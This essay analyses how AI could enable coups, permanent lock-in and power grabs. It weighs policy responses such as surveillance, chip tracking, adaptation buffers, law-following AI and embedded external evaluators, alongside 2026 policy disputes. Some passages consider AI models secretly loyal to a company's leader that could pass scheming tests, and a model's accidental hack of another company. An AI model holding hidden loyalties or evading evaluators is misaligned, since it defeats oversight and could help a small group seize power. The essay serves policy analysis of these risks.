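Forethought argues that if everyone had the same powerful AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could resist. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that in today's autocracies AI helps rulers repress people, but also helps citizens organise and makes corruption much harder to hide.

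Equal access protects a government only if defending it is about as easy as attacking it. Stead and Hobbs mention that AI might favour aggressors enough to let them overcome defenders and seize power. A coup is a surprise attack, so this is quite possible. Suppose anyone could download a model that could shut down an army's communications for one night. The government would have the same model, but it would have to protect every network all the time, while a group of colonels would need to find only one gap. The government would also have to watch every ambitious colonel, whereas it would have to watch only the intelligence agency if no one else had the model.

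Open weights could also free dictators from their suppliers. Gunitsky points out that most autocracies can't build frontier AI and have to rent it from abroad. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is building a giant data centre with OpenAI, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, so an American government could interfere. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut off both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Nobody can cut off a ruler who has downloaded the weights and owns enough chips. The ruler can also retrain the model to be loyal, which a closed model's owner might refuse to do.

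Attacks by small groups would also give leaders an excuse to seize power. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. If wide access to hacking tools made attacks on infrastructure common, a leader could use a real attack as the excuse instead of staging one.

Wider access probably makes a takeover less likely when the main threat is one company or government with a monopoly, but more likely when the tools favour whoever strikes first. Wider access to general abilities, such as analysing a budget or explaining a new law, does more good than wider access to the ability to break into military networks.

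### Abuse that nobody can correct

Extreme power concentration would be unjust even under a kind ruler, because nearly everyone would lose any say in how they live. It would be a catastrophe if the ruler were cruel or badly mistaken. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, and their rule ended because Vietnam invaded. If one group controlled the whole world, there would be no outside country to remove it.

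Researchers call it lock-in when a political order or set of values becomes so secure that later generations can't change it. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why AI could cause this. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting, and AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. Stead and Hobbs add that rulers have always needed the support of generals, spies and senior officials, who could remove them, and that loyal AI might make that support unnecessary.

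The economist Bryan Caplan made much of this argument before modern AI, in his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*. He observed that popular revolts have rarely brought down totalitarian governments. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors believed less fervently in the system. Richer and freer countries also undermined belief, since officials and citizens could compare their own country with them. Totalitarianism could therefore become stable if rulers solved the problem of succession and no free countries remained.

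Caplan thought that longer lives, better surveillance or screening people for loyalty might solve the succession problem. An AI that kept a founder's goals unchanged would solve it more directly. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. These are also guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows that he thought the main danger was the world coming under a single government. He worried that people frightened of other catastrophes would accept a world government to prevent them.

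The least certain part of the argument is that such a regime would last forever. No government has ever had this technology, and no one can test whether an AI would preserve its instructions faithfully for a thousand years. A ruler might also change their mind, or several rulers might quarrel. But even one century without any means of removing a tyrant would be a disaster.

### Could a concentrated order be benign?

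80,000 Hours gives some reasons a power grab might turn out well, though it doesn't find them very convincing. AI might create so much wealth that a ruler could make everyone richer than today's billionaires while giving up little. Dictators torture dissidents partly because they fear losing power, so a completely secure one would have less reason to. And the winner might be a decent person who took control reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI.

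Fear explains a lot of repression, and a secure ruler would have less to fear, but would also have no practical reason to be kind. Someone willing to seize the world is also probably not a typical member of the public. Even if nine out of ten possible rulers would govern well, which is a generous assumption, people under lock-in could not remove a bad one the way voters in a democracy can.

Even a benevolent ruler could be wrong about something important. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. A Roman emperor who wanted the best for humanity would probably have kept slavery. People have mostly discovered such mistakes by arguing with each other and by seeing how other societies lived. A thoughtful ruler could encourage debate, but would still choose which conclusions to act on.

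Forethought's *the value of moral diversity* adds that when people with different values shape the future, they can make moral trades, where each gives up something that matters little to them for something that matters more. For example, if one group cares mostly about preserving wild places and another about building magnificent cities, they can divide the land so that each gets most of what it wants. A single ruler who cared only about cities would have no reason to leave any wilderness. But groups that disagree deeply may also threaten or fight each other instead of trading.

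The most serious argument for concentration is that it could reduce the other dangers of AI. A single developer would have no competitors to race against, so it would be under less pressure to skimp on safety. If only one group had the most dangerous tools, a terrorist would find it much harder to make a pandemic virus. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and technical work might achieve much of this without a dictator. It also points out that the struggle to become the single holder could be extremely dangerous. A government that expected its rival to win permanent control of the world would have strong reasons to skip safety tests or to attack first.

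## Restricting access, delaying it or adapting to it

Putting dangerous AI under one group's control would protect people from terrorists but leave everyone at that group's mercy. Giving it to everyone would do the opposite. Four premises make this a dilemma:

1. A capable enough AI model gives whoever has it a way to kill huge numbers of people.
2. If many people have such a model, one of them will eventually use it this way, and defences will fail.
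3. If only a few people have it, they will gain power that nobody can check.
4. Either many people will have it or only a few will.

If all four are true, the result is mass killing or unchecked power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns of both in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that AI could help terrorists kill millions of people with biological weapons, and that governments or even AI companies could use it to seize power. He adds that an overreaction to terrorism could produce a surveillance state.

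Nobody has good figures for comparing the two dangers. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing what others said. Their figure of over 10 per cent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks covers five years and includes purely financial catastrophes. The 23 per cent that nonplus gives for a tiny group controlling the future has no such time limit and assumes superintelligence, so the two figures are of almost no use for judging which danger is greater.

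The main proposals each try to escape the dilemma by denying part of it.

| Proposal | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Worldwide policing | That someone with the means to kill millions will get the chance to use them |
| Nonproliferation | That the few holders will have nobody to check them |
| Adaptation buffers | That defences will fail, if people build them while access is still narrow |
| Resilience | That defences will fail, whoever has the tools |
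| Defensive acceleration | That defences will fail, and that improving them requires a powerful central authority |

### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom's remedy for a technology as dangerous as his "easy nukes" is to stop people from using it, even if nothing can stop them from learning how. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. Stronger global governance would deal with dangers from states, such as arms races.

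If a single attack could end civilisation and no defence existed, any policy that left gaps would eventually fail, so something this extreme might be the only way to survive. Bostrom doesn't recommend building the system now, but he considers preparing it so governments could switch it on quickly. He recognises that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

Such a system would also have trouble telling attackers from innocent people. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning an attack. The AI flags 99 per cent of them, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Officers would get about 7,900 real alerts and eight million false ones. Better AI would reduce the errors, but whoever ran the system could also use it to find political opponents. Exempting officials from surveillance would leave some potential attackers unwatched. The FBI concluded, for example, that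 the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters worked in a government laboratory. Worldwide policing therefore moves the problem of unchecked power from the owners of AI to the people running the surveillance.

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrict far fewer people. Their nonproliferation programme is aimed at terrorists and small hostile states, and has three parts.

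The first is to track advanced chips as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and confirm that discarded chips had been destroyed. Chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip can estimate its position from the time signals take to reach it from several landmarks. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip could also stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue.

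Companies would also protect their models' weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees from stealing them, but not the most capable governments. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out a superpower's spies would take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They consider publishing the weights much more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower, because publishing gives them to terrorists too. They therefore want an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

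Finally, companies would add safeguards to the models they sell and check the identities of scientists who need the dangerous abilities. A company whose model helped someone cause great harm would be presumed partly responsible.

The programme relies on the threat of sabotage under mutual assured AI malfunction to address the fear of unchecked power, but this threat does little to protect people whose own government misuses AI.

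The case for tracking chips is that terrorists can't make their own, and that compute largely determines what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. But that correlation can hold even while the compute needed for any given result steadily falls, which could soon weaken the proposed ban on virologist models. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating most virology experts on troubleshooting questions, and some open-weight models now beat o3 on general tests. Answering such questions is only part of a virologist's work, so governments could still argue about where the line should be, and open-weight models might well cross it before they agreed.

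### Why the restrictions would have to grow

Toner agrees that AI could soon make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that the only solution is to keep capable models away from most people indefinitely.

Her reason is that a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in compute to train in 2020. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

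To see how this affects a policy of restricting access, suppose the cost of training a dangerous model falls tenfold a year. The numbers of possible developers below are invented.

| Year | Cost of training | People and organisations that could afford it | Number missed if inspectors check 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 10 | Probably none |
| 2 | $10 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 | $100,000 | 10 million | 100,000 |

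To miss only one possible developer, inspectors would have to check 90 per cent of them at the start, 99.99 per cent after two years and 99.99999 per cent after four, when there would be ten million. Nearly all of the ten million would have no interest in weapons, but inspectors would still have to look into their computers. The policy becomes more invasive as it covers more people, and less effective because missing the same small share means missing more developers. An open-weight release would make the problem worse, since people could then get the model without training anything.

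### Using the delay

Toner proposes treating the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available as an adaptation buffer, in which society builds defences. Governments could expand DNA order screening, stockpile protective equipment, develop drugs that work against many viruses, and help power and water companies improve their security.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities before they appear. If tests give six months' warning and open-weight models then take six months to catch up, defenders have a year instead of six months. Toner therefore supports trials that measure how much AI helps people with the steps of making biological weapons.

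This makes her position closer to her opponents' than it appears in the debate. She describes Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, but they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say it gives policymakers time to increase resilience. Both sides favour some delay and some preparation. They disagree about how much freedom to give up for a longer delay, and about what to do when the delay ends.

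The best objection is that people may waste the time they have to prepare. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known pathogens. Toner thought the buffer for this capability had already begun by then, but in 2026 there were still gaps in the screening of DNA orders. Project Glasswing gave well-staffed software companies a useful head start, but it was too short for many hospitals and utilities.

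Toner admits that the buffer may be too short even if people use it well. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new kinds of attack become possible within a few years, during an economic or international crisis. Faster AI progress might help defenders write patches or design vaccines, but it wouldn't make a city council approve a new water system any sooner.

While a delay lasts, it also gives the model's owner exclusive use of the capability. This is a small drawback when a six-month lead means a somewhat better model. But if AI research speeds up enough for six months to bring a huge advantage, a delay that protects the public from terrorists could also help the owner dominate the public.

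### Resilience

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them from measures that reduce the harm those capabilities do. They call the second group adaptation, and divide it into three kinds. An attack on a power grid could involve all three:

- Avoidance makes the attack less likely, for example through agreements between countries to track and prosecute the attackers.
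- Defence makes it less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws in the grid's software.
- Remedy limits the damage if it succeeds, for example through backup power for hospitals and practice in restarting the grid.

In a simple model,

expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × damage from each success

so halving all three cuts the expected harm by seven-eighths, even though no single measure is especially effective. Most of these measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't require anyone to decide who may have a model.

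Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that society adapted to earlier hacking tools. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Defenders used them too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The transition was still painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

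Kapoor and Narayanan also think restrictions are brittle, because a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat them and leave people who had relied on them unprepared. Governments would then want stronger restrictions, perhaps on individual model releases or on researchers moving abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. This is a fair demand, and Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet it by rejecting licences for AI developers and proposing to ban open weights only for models above a set level of danger.

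The weakness of resilience is that it needs many institutions to do their jobs well. A president can restrict a company with one order, but protecting every hospital requires money from legislators, cooperation between agencies, and competent technical staff in thousands of places. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government is not known for doing this well, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Bernardi and colleagues point out that countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

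Resilience is also less reassuring against the worst attacks. Halving the damage from a cyberattack may turn a crisis into a nuisance, but halving the deaths from a pandemic that would have killed a billion people still leaves 500 million dead. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments can block the later steps of a biological attack by controlling materials and screening orders. Those controls are the right place to start, though they also restrict access, to laboratory supplies instead of models.

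### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He called this "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better vaccines, more secure software, and systems that let people check claims without trusting a single authority.

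This idea is attractive because it addresses both halves of the dilemma. Air that carries fewer viruses protects people from biological weapons, whether a terrorist or a government uses them. People who can defend themselves easily also have less reason to accept a powerful protector. Buterin uses Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer, as an example of how easy defence can protect freedom.

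But speeding up defence doesn't slow down offence. AI companies earn money from general-purpose models whether or not those models help attackers. A landlord who installs air filters, by contrast, pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, because the filters also protect people the tenants would have infected. A government will therefore probably have to pay for many of the defences. It is also hard to tell in advance which technologies are defensive, since an AI that finds flaws for engineers to fix will find the same flaws for a criminal.

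In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered a stronger measure in case liability rules were not enough. Governments would be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's chips and leave another's running. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose chips that need regular permission to work, but theirs would let officials block particular owners. Buterin's version would give its operators much less power to favour anyone, but it would still need the kind of worldwide agreement that defensive acceleration is supposed to make less necessary.

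### The dispute of July 2026

The argument over open-weight models became political in July 2026. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that scored near the top of standard tests and was much cheaper than its rivals, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that American officials were again discussing ways to restrict Chinese models. The year before, they had considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which would effectively bar Americans from using their models without a licence. They had also considered a security warning, supply-chain rules, and an order making American companies liable for breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Colleagues who feared that these measures would stifle innovation blocked all four.

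The administration also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials defended ordinary distillation and open-weight models but called covert, industrial-scale copying theft. British and American government testers found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. This weakened the security case for an emergency ban on K3, but not the complaint about copying.

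On 24 July, technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others signed it, according to Lawfare. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outsiders can find faults in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

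Google and OpenAI signed the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He said the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield Anthropic from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

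Both sides fear concentrated power, but in different hands. The letter warns about a few companies controlling essential technology. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He points out that such a government might train its most dangerous model in secret and never release it.

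They disagree about whether giving many people a capability helps defenders more than attackers. The letter argues that it does, citing the history of open-source software. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where he thinks attackers could have the advantage. Both may be right about their own examples. Even for software, though, the letter's claim fits a browser maker that can send out a fix in days much better than it fits a hospital with old machines.

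Amodei says tests before release should settle such questions. Tests can show what a model helps an attacker do, but whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on how quickly hospitals install fixes and whether a country has enough masks, and the tests can't measure either.

He also leaves open what should happen when an open-weight model fails. If the developer may release it anyway, the test protects nobody, and if not, the test is effectively a ban on that model. The Just Security article suggests allowing only models that pass onto the market. This would give companies a strong reason to make their models safer, but it has the same weakness that Amodei sees in a ban, because a terrorist can still download a model that American businesses may not use.

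Effective testing would therefore need China's cooperation, as Amodei accepts. He thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons may be possible because they would endanger China too. In July China's leader, Xi Jinping, endorsed open source but also called for "security and controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

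The American government mostly left open models alone. Its August framework lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for review before release, and says that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government had still not published the framework in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was unclear which models the framework covered. A review that outsiders can't examine may catch dangerous models, but it also gives officials influence over AI companies, and voters and courts can't easily check that influence.

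### What export controls can reach

Export controls can cover chips, access to closed models and unpublished weights, but they can't recall weights that anyone can download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a US rule from January 2025 that restricted the export of some closed models' weights but excluded published ones. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

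Controls on closed models can work immediately, but they sometimes block more people than intended. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the June 2026 order against foreign use of Anthropic's two best models also cut off American customers, because the company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

Chips are easier to control than files, but the rules have had gaps. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* clarified that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even at their foreign branches. By then, hundreds of thousands of chips may already have reached Chinese-linked firms abroad, according to an industry source cited in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. The guidance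 did not require data centres to stop using them. The US government has also loosened some controls. In January it began reviewing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of large amounts of American computing power in foreign data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with Moonshot say the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access. They also say that better safeguards against distillation have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

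If these accounts are right, controls on chips and distillation can slow open-weight models without banning them. A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. Moonshot's delay would therefore add roughly three months to the time before the public could download a Moonshot model with a given capability, assuming that each release was as close to the frontier as before.

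Chinese developers can still offset part of the shortage with better methods. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Another developer may publish an equally capable model first, so slowing one company doesn't guarantee defenders extra time.

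## Ways to share access and check the owners

Other people can share in a dangerous model even if only its owners have a copy. A society could license a few laboratories to use the model for the public's benefit, tax the profits, and let citizens decide what the licences allow. Seger and colleagues distinguish four kinds of sharing: use, development, profits and governance. They rank governance highest because sharing the other three is good only if the people affected want it.

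### Tiered access

With tiered access, a company unlocks dangerous abilities only for people it has checked, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

Suppose three people ask to use the same restricted AI capability, one that predicts how a flu virus might change to escape current vaccines. Its predictions could help someone design a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

Suppose a biologist at a vaccine institute gives an AI company her name, her employer and proof that her laboratory is safe. The company approves her and keeps a record of her questions. It refuses an anonymous user who provides none of this. That user is probably harmless, perhaps a curious student, but the company can't tell. A head of government passes any identity check and has a good reason to ask, since the country needs to prepare for a pandemic. But the checks are designed to catch terrorists and impostors, so they don't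 address the danger that a ruler might vaccinate one population and threaten another.

It would be safer to give access to the public health agency's scientists and let the legislature inspect the record of those scientists' questions. The company may struggle to insist on this, because the same government can regulate it or cut off its exports.

Tiered access also fails if a vetted person turns out to be dangerous. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was an army researcher who would probably have passed vetting. Tiered access gives the company a lot of discretion, too. An applicant the company turns down can usually only ask it to reconsider or try a competitor.

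The public could instead help write the criteria. Seger and colleagues describe assemblies of randomly chosen people who hear from experts before making recommendations. Random selection matters because volunteers tend to have a stake in the result. Meta has used such assemblies for some of its policy questions. But a company can ignore an assembly's advice unless a law or contract requires it to comply.

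### Selling the strongest model and obeying the law

Cotra has two proposals for stopping the leading AI company from gaining unaccountable power. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally. No company could then keep a far stronger model for itself, and the public would have some idea of what the best models can do.

If "anyone" can buy the model, as Cotra writes, anonymous users can too. The duty to sell would therefore need an exception for abilities such as weapons design, and the company's own staff should have to pass the same checks as outsiders to use those abilities. Otherwise the exception would restore the private advantage that the duty to sell was meant to remove.

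A company could also obey the rule while defeating its purpose. It might charge a price that nobody can pay, or run a million copies of the model for its own research and sell only enough computing time to run 10,000, leaving its customers with a hundredth of the labour. Selling access to the model makes distillation (training another model on its outputs) easier, so a rule against concentrated power would speed up the spread of dangerous abilities.

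Cotra's other proposal is to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently. This directly targets secret loyalties. Such a model would refuse if the chief executive asked it to hack a rival or the army, or if a head of government asked it to help with an illegal arrest.

Laws are often unclear, however, and a model must decide in seconds questions that courts take months to settle. A model that refused whenever the law was in doubt would be useless for much ordinary business. A ruler who controls the legislature can also legalize an abuse before ordering it. Law-following AI would protect people well against a plot by a company and fairly well against a president who breaks the law, but hardly at all against a dictatorship whose laws permit abuse.

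Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level so that none could overpower the others. She notes that this is hard to arrange and that a closer race leaves developers less time to make their models safe.

### Access for several branches of government

A president who has the only strong model in government can outwork the legislature, the courts and the public auditors, who are supposed to check the president. If they had models of similar strength, they could examine a thousand-page budget or a mass of emergency orders as quickly as the president's staff could write them.

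Dangerous abilities call for a different arrangement, in which several branches of government must approve each use. Suppose a president, a legislature and a court each have an independent 10 per cent chance of approving an abuse. The risk is 10 per cent if the president decides alone, 2.8 per cent if any two of the three must agree, and 0.1 per cent if all three must. The last two figures are too low where one party controls all three branches, because their decisions are then not independent. Requiring more approvals also slows the response to a real emergency, and all the branches might rely on the same company's model, with the same hidden fault.

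### Public compute and shared income

Governments can also pay for computing power and let researchers apply to use it. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot programme to do this in January 2024, with some of the resources donated by companies. Publicly funded computing power makes researchers less dependent on the companies they study. Researchers can also use it to build models. With French government funding, the company Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 volunteers to build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. BLOOM never rivalled the best closed models, and public budgets have fallen much further behind private ones since then. As Seger and colleagues point out, computing power can also help people misuse AI, so whoever hands it out has to consider what applicants will do with it.

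None of this gives people an income if machines take their jobs. The Windfall Clause is a proposal for AI companies to sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits in any year when those profits exceed a set share of world output, such as 1 per cent. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so at 1 per cent a company would owe nothing until its annual profit exceeded $1.1 trillion. The clause is insurance against an extreme future, so it would do little about a moderate rise in inequality, and companies can decline to sign it.

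Governments could tax AI companies' profits to pay everyone a basic income, or they could give people shares or other assets, known as capital grants. Suppose AI companies are worth $10 trillion and a public fund owns a tenth of them on behalf of 340 million people. Each person's portion is worth about $2,900 and, at a 5 per cent return, earns about $147 a year. These payments would replace wages only if AI companies became vastly more valuable. A fund that bought shares early would grow with the companies, but a government that waited might have to take the shares from owners powerful enough to resist.

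Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help cover a budget deficit. Shares that people own personally are harder to take away, though poor people may have to sell them.

The arrangements differ in who makes the decisions and how somebody could challenge them.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can appeal |
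|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Usually the company | A refused applicant, but often only to the company |
| Duty to sell | Legislators set the rule and a regulator enforces it | Customers and rivals, to the regulator or a court |
| Law-following AI | Legislators and courts, though the model must apply the law on the spot | Users, to a court, usually after the event |
| Access for several branches | Each branch, within its legal powers | The other branches, and citizens through the courts |
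| Public compute | The agency that allots computing time | Researchers, if the agency has a review process |
| Shared income | Legislators, or the body that distributes the donations | Voters, or whoever the contract names |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Cotra says both of her rules would need a third party to check that companies obeyed. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may already have used the model internally for a long time. It says such tests could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

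In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that a team from METR now works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, such as details of training.

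Earlier work by METR shows what an outsider can learn from private documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

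OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publishing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is valuable because readers will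 at least know that something is missing.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

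Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. More importantly, Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Amodei's comparison to bank supervision is therefore too generous, because a bank can't make its government supervisor leave. Funding is also a problem. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

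These evaluators can't stop a company from doing anything, but they still make it harder for the company to mislead the public. They offer less protection against a power grab. In its pilot, for example, Apollo tests whether models secretly work against their developer's intentions. A model secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive might pass. To find it, evaluators would have to treat the people running the company as suspects too.

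### The White House commitment and the EU's powers

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, prevent models from hacking into other systems, allow outside assessments, and have an independent board committee review reports on their controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced any way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was only a start.

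A public promise has some force, because journalists and investors can hold a company to it. But the companies that think they have the most to gain from breaking it are the most likely to do so, and a lead in AI could soon be worth much more than a good reputation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation instead, so that developers pay for the harm they cause. The commitment also covers only what companies do, so it places no limit on how a president uses their models.

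The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict it or order it off the European market. It can also fine the model's provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion. A provider can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel or change the fine.

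The Act has gaps where concentrated power is most worrying. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a company that keeps its best model to itself. It also exempts military and national security uses, so it would not stop the head of government in the flu example from asking the army for what the health agency refused.

### Would rules protect the largest companies?

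Rules cost money to follow, and large companies can afford them more easily. If a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and security, a company earning $10 billion spends 0.2 per cent of its income on it, while a company earning $40 million spends half.

This objection became prominent in September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Other AI leaders supported him. Critics feared that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the leading laboratories just as many others were trying to catch up, as Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

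The effect of a slowdown depends on who has to slow down. Suppose the leaders halve their speed while a company four months behind continues at full speed. If that company can make the same progress without copying the leaders, it catches up after eight months. A slowdown that covers only the leaders therefore weakens their position without delaying dangerous models for long. A slowdown that covers everyone delays those models for longer and keeps the leaders in front.

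Supporters of a slowdown can reply that not slowing down may concentrate power even more, because a four-month lead is a bigger advantage the faster AI research goes. Legislators can also exempt companies whose models are well below the dangerous level, and pay for tests that small developers can't afford. I find this reply convincing as long as governments don't let the largest companies write the rules, which they will be tempted to do because those companies know the most about the technology.

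### Universities and poorer countries

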